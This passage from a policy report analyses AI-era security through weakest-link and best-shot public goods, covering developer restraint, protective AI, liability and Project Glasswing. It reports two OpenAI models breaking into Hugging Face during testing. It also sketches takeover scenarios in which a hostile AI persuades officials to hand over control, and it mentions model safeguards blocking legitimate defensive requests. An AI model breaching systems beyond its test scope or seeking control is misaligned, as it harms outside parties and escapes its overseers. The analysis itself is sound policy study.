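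Even a model that trails by half a year can do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers can also fail by accident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, during an internal test. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls this the first reported case of frontier models breaching another company's defenses during their developer's evaluation. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its models, just as an islander has no say in how well her neighbor maintains a dike.

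A yearly chance of 10 percent should therefore include accidents as well as deliberate defection. Promises address only deliberate defection, so even developers who fully trust one another's intentions need to know how well each contains its models. A breach in a dike would flood the whole island, but the break-in did not expose every company at once. It is therefore better evidence that one developer's lapse can harm an outsider than that AI containment is a strict weakest link.

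The incident also showed that restraint can hinder defenders. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

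Delangue describes the design of a defense, which others can copy, while Papadatos describes its adoption. Papadatos has the stronger case on timing, because Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff to use an open-weight model during an attack, and few hospitals could do the same.

### What developers have promised

Under the weakest-link rule, developers who all want restraint should match one another. Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 looks like such matching. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

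In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

One would also expect both events in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. Suppose two developers each get 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race, while one that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone brings 7, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but if it brings 12, each prefers to race whatever the other does. In both cases, a developer that expects its rival to race will race too, since 3 is better than 0.

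Anthropic's condition is about how far behind competitors are, not whether they are holding back, so it does not show which payoffs Anthropic faces. Whatever the payoffs, a company with a close rival could refuse to pause, and a company with a large lead could pause without a rival quickly overtaking it.

OpenAI's pledge is better evidence of matching, since Altman explicitly tied it to what Anthropic had done. But hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and OpenAI made the pledge two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it had good reason to reassure the public. A company that intended to keep racing could therefore have made the same promise.

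Neither event comes close to providing a stronger test, which would be whether a developer gives up something valuable when it can verify that all its capable rivals are holding back and knows it would gain by defecting.

Even developers who prefer mutual restraint may fail to achieve it, as the large groups of students did in the weakest-link experiments. With the first set of payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all rivals will hold back is above 50 percent. If each rival has a 10 percent chance of defecting, that chance is 66 percent for a developer with four rivals, so it holds back. With nineteen rivals, the chance is only 14 percent, so the developer races.

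The two sets of payoffs call for different remedies. If racing alone brings 7, reliable inspections may be enough, because they can assure each developer that its rival is holding back. If it brings 12, inspections alone change nothing. A penalty of 6 for racing would make holding back the better choice in both cases, whatever the rival did. A government that does not know which game developers are playing therefore has good reason to prefer penalties. But it can penalize only developers within its reach. Blomquist and colleagues think states also face a prisoner's dilemma, because each fears spending on safety while a competitor builds offensive capabilities.

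### One protective AI for everyone

Because restraint works only if every developer takes part, some people look for protection that needs only one supplier. They hope that a single capable AI system that reliably does what its overseers intend, or a coalition that controls one, could protect the whole world. In the modest version, the AI would find software flaws, design vaccines and watch for attacks. In the most ambitious version, it would carry out what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents anyone else from building an AI able to destroy humanity.

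The case for the proposal is partly numerical. If five projects each have an independent 30 percent chance of producing a trustworthy protective AI, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with only a 59 percent chance that all five developers in the earlier example hold back for a year. Compression also makes a small lead more valuable. Even Kokotajlo, in his reply to Buterin, accepted that a friendly AI could counter any particular form of attack in time if it was not far behind the leader.

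Supporters also argue that some weapons may be so cheap to use and so hard to stop that defending every target is hopeless. Someone would then have to prevent such weapons from spreading, and only an actor well ahead of the others could do it.

The 83 percent figure is too optimistic if the projects use similar methods to make their AI trustworthy. If those methods all succeed or fail together, five projects have the same 30 percent chance as one. The best-shot rule also rewards speed in a race, because the project that finishes first becomes the protector, even though it may have finished first by spending less time on safety.

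### One undefended domain

Critics of the proposal object that a hostile AI would need to win in only one domain. It might release a pathogen, disable power grids or persuade officials to hand over control, and even the best defenses elsewhere would then be worthless. A protective AI may be a best-shot good in that one successful supplier is enough, but defending every domain is a weakest-link task. If the AI has an independent 95 percent chance of defending each of five domains, it has a 77 percent chance of defending all five.

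The protector may also face limits that the attacker ignores. It has to obey the law and get permission from the owners of the computers and buildings it protects, whereas a hostile AI could break into any useful machine.

Defenders of the proposal reply that an attack usually takes several steps, and the protector can interrupt any of them. If general monitoring independently stopped four out of five attacks before they reached a domain's own defenses, the chance of losing each domain would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of holding all five would be 95 percent. This is a good argument for slow attacks that leave traces, but like Lohn's calculations, it depends on the layers of defense failing independently.

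A more radical reply is that the protector could stop dangerous AI projects before they produced an attacker. It would then not have to defend every domain, but it would need power over other people's laboratories and data centers.

### Concentrated power

Many people would fear this power as much as the dangers it is supposed to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what could happen if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might gain a "strategic monopoly" that left its rivals at its mercy, and it could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime permanent.

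They also doubt that rivals would let the project finish. A state that saw a competitor nearing such a monopoly could sabotage its training runs or attack its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it.

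The sabotage this objection describes is itself a best-shot activity, because one capable rival can wreck the project. One project can therefore build the protective AI only if every rival able to sabotage it chooses not to. The proposal was meant to avoid depending on everyone's restraint, but it still depends on the restraint of these rivals.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can detect a project in time and disrupt it without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy but accept that keeping the standoff stable could require care. They recommend clear warnings about how a state would escalate, openness about data centers, and building those centers far from cities. Rivals could still fail to detect a well-hidden project.

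Relying on generous leaders is a poor safeguard against tyranny, since nobody else could do anything if those leaders changed their minds. Some supporters of concentrated control argue that a few generous leaders would be enough, because advanced AI might create so much wealth that giving everyone a very good life would take only a tiny share of the resources held by the people in charge.

Sharing control among rivals is a more convincing answer, because a government inside the coalition has less reason to sabotage the project and can object to abuses. Any member with a veto can also block the protection, so the coalition should be small. But a state left outside keeps its reason to attack, so the coalition must include every state able to wreck the project. If there are three such states and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a year, there is a 73 percent chance that all three stay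 for the year, compared with 12 percent for twenty developers with the same individual chance of leaving.

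## What to start first, and how to depend on fewer adopters

A planner who cannot pay for every defense at once has to decide which to start first. The model of exposure windows seems to favor weakest-link defenses, for these reasons:

- They take longest to put in place, because protection waits for the last adopter.
- Faster research does little to shorten that wait, because people still have to install equipment, pass laws and train staff.
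- Best-shot defenses can be left until later, because better AI will do the same research faster and more cheaply.

If AI makes research ten times as fast, starting a research project a year early saves later researchers only about five weeks of work, whereas starting a rollout that AI cannot speed up a year early saves a full year. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra money for searching by hand makes a difference only until the AI arrives.

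A long lag can also be a reason to start with something else. Suppose an attack will be possible in two years and the rollout takes 10.4 years. The last operator will be more than eight years late even if everyone begins today. Starting the rollout a year earlier still removes a year of exposure, but the same money might finish a smaller project in time.

### Waiting for cheaper adoption

One argument for waiting is that AI may make adoption itself faster and cheaper. Suppose the 100 operators each need two years on average, and in three years AI cuts this average to six months. The last operator finishes after about 4.8 years if they all start now, and after about 5.6 years if they all wait three years. Starting three years earlier therefore saves only about nine months, because the same work takes a quarter of the time with AI.

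The head start can be expensive. Suppose installation costs 100 per operator now and 25 in three years. By then, 78 of the operators who started early will have paid the higher price, and the whole rollout will have cost about 8,300, compared with 2,500 if everyone had waited. The group pays the extra 5,800 for nine more months of protection, which is worthwhile only if a month of exposure costs it more than about 650.

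If AI speeds up only the operators that were already quick, the group still has to wait for the slow ones, and starting three years later delays the defense by a full three years. Evidence on how firms adopt AI suggests this is a serious possibility, so the case for starting early is much stronger for slow operators than for the group as a whole.

In the earlier example, 90 operators took one year on average and the other 10 took 11. The last quick operator finished after about 5 years and the last slow one after 32. The quick ones could therefore wait for a cheaper version without delaying full protection, as long as the slow ones started at once. Governments often do the opposite and begin with the large, well-staffed organizations that are easiest to sign up. That makes sense when each adopter adds protection of its own, but not in a strict weakest-link case.

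### Unknown threats and slow best-shot projects

An early rollout may also defend against the wrong threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the major challenges of the following century. If ten attacks are equally likely and only one will happen, a universal rollout against one of them has a 90 percent chance of being wasted. The defense may also be poorly designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI risks as uneven and largely untested.

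This objection is weaker against measures that help with many threats. Air filters work against unidentified pathogens, and an automatic update channel can deliver patches for flaws found later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests building tools that can rapidly patch critical infrastructure before AI becomes good at attacking it. Such tools shorten the adoption lag for every later patch, so their value does not depend on predicting a particular flaw.

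For narrower defenses, operators could agree in advance on an event that would start the rollout. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar trigger for recognizing that AI has begun to speed up research dramatically, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Agreeing on a trigger would save the time operators otherwise spend arguing over whether a danger is real, but it would not make installation faster.

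The claim that best-shot defenses can wait is the weakest part of the argument. Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took far less time than testing it. A country that wants to make the next vaccine quickly needs factories, trial sites and legal authority before it has a vaccine to test or produce. Even research that AI will do can need early preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting specialized data now and removing procurement rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI when they need it.

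Whether a defense is weakest-link or best-shot is only a rough guide to how early it should start. A better guide is how long its slowest step will take once AI has sped up everything it can. A factory that takes three years to build should start before a rollout that takes one, even though the factory serves a best-shot defense. Weakest-link defenses often have a slow step because many separate people have to act, which is also a reason to redesign them so that fewer people have to.

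### Suppliers, defaults, standards and isolation

One way to depend on fewer adopters is to move the work of defense to a few suppliers. Nouri (2025) notes in *To defend against malicious AI* that major email providers already use AI to catch phishing messages that get past simpler filters. Each provider protects all its customers, who would otherwise have to recognize those messages themselves. Companies that run their own mail servers still have to find their own protection.

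Countries can make a similar change at their borders. Arce and Sandler (2002), in *Regional Public Goods*, describe a region that wants to keep out an agricultural pest. Its members can save a lot of money by inspecting goods at the region's outer edge instead of at every border inside it. Fewer countries then have to inspect, but their defense is still a weakest-link good, since a pest that gets past one careless border state can reach all the others.

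With automatic defaults, every machine still needs the defense, but its owner doesn't have to decide to turn it on. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers even though Microsoft had released a patch the month before. Windows XP already had a firewall that could have stopped the worm from getting in, but Microsoft had shipped it switched off. A year later, Microsoft released an update that switched it on. Once the update was installed, the firewall protected even owners who had never heard of one. Defaults work well when a defense rarely disrupts normal use, but much less well for a power plant that has to test every change.

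Minimum standards target the parties that would otherwise do least. Arce and Sandler give the example of the Basle Capital Accord of 1988, in which the rich countries in the Group of Ten agreed on how much capital their international banks had to hold. Until then, a country could help its banks compete by letting them hold less. The accord also had some influence outside the group, because customers pressed other banks to meet the same standard. But the accord took 15 years of effort, which is far too long for a standard that has to be ready before AI compresses decades of invention into a few years.

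The remaining option is to isolate those who do not adopt. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Arce and Sandler explain that this gave developing countries a reason to give up a cheap technology. The restriction worked only as a penalty, because all countries share the same ozone layer and none could be shielded from another's emissions. A company that refuses connections from unpatched machines also protects its own network, while giving the owners of those machines a reason to patch.

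Isolation suits parties that could adopt a defense but benefit from not adopting it. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* mentions tax havens, whose lax rules defeat other countries' measures against tax evasion. More money would not give a tax haven a reason to tighten its rules. Isolation is much harder to justify against a party that cannot afford the defense, particularly if helping that party would cost less than isolating it.

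### Money or help in kind

Under the weakest-link rule, a rich party can gain by giving money to a poor one, even if it cares only about itself. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) shows why with a model in which two countries each divide their wealth between private spending and a weakest-link public good.

Suppose a country's welfare is its private spending multiplied by the level of the good, so that each country would like to spend half its wealth on the good. The rich country has 9 and the poor one has 3. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1.5 and the rich one matches it. If the rich country gives away 1, the poor country has 4 and contributes 2. The rich country matches this, so its private spending falls from 7.5 to 6, but its welfare rises from 11.3 to 12.

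The rich country could also help in kind by paying directly for 1 unit of the poor country's contribution. The poor country would then add only 1 unit of its own and keep 2 for private spending, as it would have with the cash. But the two kinds of aid have different effects when one country is much poorer, as the last two rows show.

| Wealth and aid | Level of the good | Rich country's welfare | Poor country's welfare |
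|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3, no aid | 1.5 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 and 3, gift of 1 in cash or in kind | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 11 and 1, no aid | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 11 and 1, gift of 3 in cash | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 11 and 1, gift of 2.75 in kind | 2.75 | 15.1 | 2.8 |

When the gap is wide, the rich country does best by supplying the poor country's entire contribution. This provides more of the good than giving cash would, but the poor country would rather have the cash because it could spend half the money on other things.

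Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler studied the choice between giving cash and giving help in kind in 2002. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, if two countries are equally efficient at producing the good, giving cash instead of help in kind can leave at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Arce and Sandler conclude that a donor with a cost advantage should do the work itself and other donors should send money. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few countries sent medical staff and the rest sent cash.

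Lei and colleagues tested the theory with 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each round, the experimenters divided 10 units of wealth between the two players, either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. They chose payoffs for which the theory predicted that cash and in-kind aid would produce the same result under either division. But cash produced more of the good when the gap was small, and in-kind aid produced more when the gap was large. Most pairs provided too little of the good under either kind of aid. When the richer players could choose, they preferred to give in-kind aid even where cash would have served them better.

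Real donors have further reasons to prefer help in kind. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, point out that a recipient can spend cash on something else. A donor can attach conditions but may be unwilling to enforce them if that means abandoning a country it wants to help. Arce and Sandler add that recipients may do less for themselves if they expect donors to step in. Nouri recommends validated tools, deployment guides and public support for small utilities, schools and local governments. Most of this is help in kind, which seems right for organizations with too few technical staff to turn money into security quickly.

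Helping a single laggard can be worthwhile. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that when participants know only their own costs, a fall in even one participant's likely costs benefits everybody. Under the best-shot rule, by contrast, Jayaraman and Kanbur find that a self-interested donor should give no money and instead do the research itself and share the result.

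### Liability and standards for operators

Governments can also make parties pay when a system fails. Varian shows that the right way to do this depends on the aggregation rule. An example with Alma, Boris and Clara illustrates his results. Each gains 10 if their system works, and they pay 1, 2 and 5 respectively per unit of effort.

Under summation, the law should charge Alma, because she can prevent failure most cheaply. Left alone, she supplies 2.30 units of effort, although 3.40 would be best for the group. If she has to pay the other two's combined loss of 20 whenever the system fails, she supplies 3.40. The money can go to Boris and Clara as compensation. Each then gets 10 whether or not the system works and has no reason to contribute, but under summation they should not be contributing anyway. Varian warns that this result is delicate, since generous compensation could tempt people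 to seek injury or attract many plaintiffs after every failure.

The same rule fails under the weakest link. It is called strict liability because Alma pays however careful she has been. If Boris and Clara know she will compensate them in full, they make no effort. The minimum effort is then zero whatever Alma does, and she pays for a failure she could not have prevented.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets the standard of due care at the level that is best for the group, here 1.32 units from each party. If the system fails, anyone who fell short of the standard pays the others' losses, and anyone who met it owes nothing. Suppose Alma and Boris comply. If Clara supplies only the 0.69 she would prefer, the system fails half the time and she owes 20 each time it does, so she loses about 8.5 on average. She gains 0.7 if she meets the standard, so she complies too. Varian adds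 that other equilibria remain, but the legal standard gives everyone an obvious level to expect from the others.

Clara still has reason to oppose the law, because without it she could have had 1.5. Alma gains 1.7 from the standard and Boris gains 1.1, so they could pay her the 0.8 difference and still gain. A due-care standard therefore works well with aid to the weakest operators, and the aid may make it easier to pass.

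These results suggest different rules for writing software and for installing patches. The maker of a program can usually prevent a flaw far more cheaply than its customers can, so liability for flaws should fall mainly on the maker. Installing patches across a group of connected machines is closer to a weakest-link problem, so each operator should face a standard, such as a deadline for installing critical patches. Neither rule is needed where an unpatched machine harms only its owner.

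The standard should reflect what the whole group can afford, not what its best member can do. If the court demanded 3.40 units from everyone, Clara would lose 7.3 by complying. She would do better to supply 1.79 and risk paying damages, but she would still lose about 4 on average, so she would leave the system if she could. In practice, a small utility that could not comply might shut down or hide its failures.

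Varian's model also assumes that courts can observe effort and that losers can pay. Either assumption may fail for a small firm that causes a billion-dollar outage, or for an operator in another country. Inspections and fines before any failure would work better in those cases. AI is shortening the time attackers need, so a fixed deadline could soon be too generous. Regulators could instead set one that shortens automatically when attackers get faster.

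### Early access for defenders

Each of these methods tries to make protection arrive sooner. AI developers can also delay attacks by letting defenders use a dangerous AI system before anyone else. In this report's model, withholding an attack tool for r years shortens the exposure window by r years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the related point that society's defenses depend on how much time passes between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it.

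Restricting a model to defenders delays attackers, who could otherwise use it to find the same flaws just as quickly. It does not make defenders faster. The delay is valuable only if defenders finish the repairs before it ends.

The largest test so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic held back a general release because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. In June, it announced that about 150 more organizations would join (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it widened access again, for security teams it had vetted (The Hacker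 News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious ones by May 22, and concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that outside reviewers assessed 1,752 of the flaws Claude Mythos had rated serious. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and confirmed 62.4 percent as serious.

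Repairs to open-source projects lagged far behind:

| Date | Source | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | The Indian Express | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| May 22, 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance | 1,596 findings disclosed to 281 projects | 97 |
| November 9, 2026 | VulnCheck | 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public | 217 |

The middle row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The last row comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

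The total of 217 leaves out many repairs that partners made to their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send updates straight to its users, while many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. At the new volume of reports, writing and checking patches has become a bottleneck too, at least for volunteers. Murphy and Stone had argued that writing patches was not the bottleneck, and Project Zero's record supported them, but that record reflected the smaller number of flaws that human researchers could find.

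Some of the findings may also be mistaken or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gap comes from overworked maintainers, how much from false alarms and how much from unrecorded fixes.

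It is also unclear how long the head start lasted. If downloadable models trail by the 4 to 7 months AISI measured, they would have matched the April model between August and November. However, the July tests of Kimi K3 suggest they may take longer after such a large jump. Attackers also had other tools. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google had already confirmed an attack using a previously unknown flaw and an exploit developed with AI.

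The early access therefore seems to have given real protection to well-staffed companies, but much less to projects that depend on volunteers or organizations that are slow to install patches. A longer delay would help only if more repairs got done during it. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers handle the reports. A tested patch would help a volunteer more than a report would, for the same reason that help in kind can work better than cash for a very poor country.

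### The costs of relying on one supplier

A supplier that can protect everyone at once can also harm everyone at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate the update had already crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

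CrowdStrike installed the fault quickly from one central point, but it could not remove it the same way because many of the machines could no longer start. Recovery took days because it depended on thousands of technicians repairing those machines one at a time.

Releasing updates in stages reduces this danger. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of the machines and checked the results before continuing, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines. The drawback is that the other 99 percent get protection later, which matters if attackers exploit a flaw within hours. A supplier could use a short wait for urgent fixes and a longer one for everything else.

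Using several suppliers is the other precaution, but its effect depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a major failure in a given year. With one supplier, there is a 2 percent chance that all operators lose service. With two that each serve half the operators and fail independently, the chance that all operators lose service falls to 0.04 percent, but the chance that at least half do rises to almost 4 percent. Two suppliers are therefore much safer if the group needs only half its operators to keep essential services running, but they nearly double the chance of failure if it needs all of them.

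A best-shot supplier may also decline to share. Jayaraman and Kanbur ask whether research that a rich country does on behalf of others suits the needs of poorer countries, whether those countries can have the results for free, and whether they have the means to use them. COVID-19 vaccines met the first condition reasonably well, but not the second for most of 2021. A country that relies on another's protective technology should agree on terms for sharing it before an emergency, while the owner has less reason to keep everything for itself.

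Rivals may fear a defense even if it works perfectly, because a shield can make it safer for its owner to attack. Missile defense is the classic example. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if the shielded country strikes first and destroys 90 percent of its rival's warheads, only 100 remain for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all.

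The rival may respond by building more missiles, or by planning to fire early in a crisis before it loses them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The same fear applies to other defenses insofar as they protect only one side and weaken the other's ability to retaliate. A published software patch does neither. A country would come closer to doing both if it used an exclusive AI model to secure its own networks while its rivals' networks stayed vulnerable. The fear would be strongest if one government controlled a single protective AI.

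Sharing the defense would remove the imbalance, but rivals have to believe the offer. When President Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defense technology, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. To make its promise credible, a government could share parts of the defense early, while it still has something to gain from its rival's cooperation. But sharing a design also shows the rival the defense's weaknesses, which is a smaller problem for a vaccine than for a missile interceptor.
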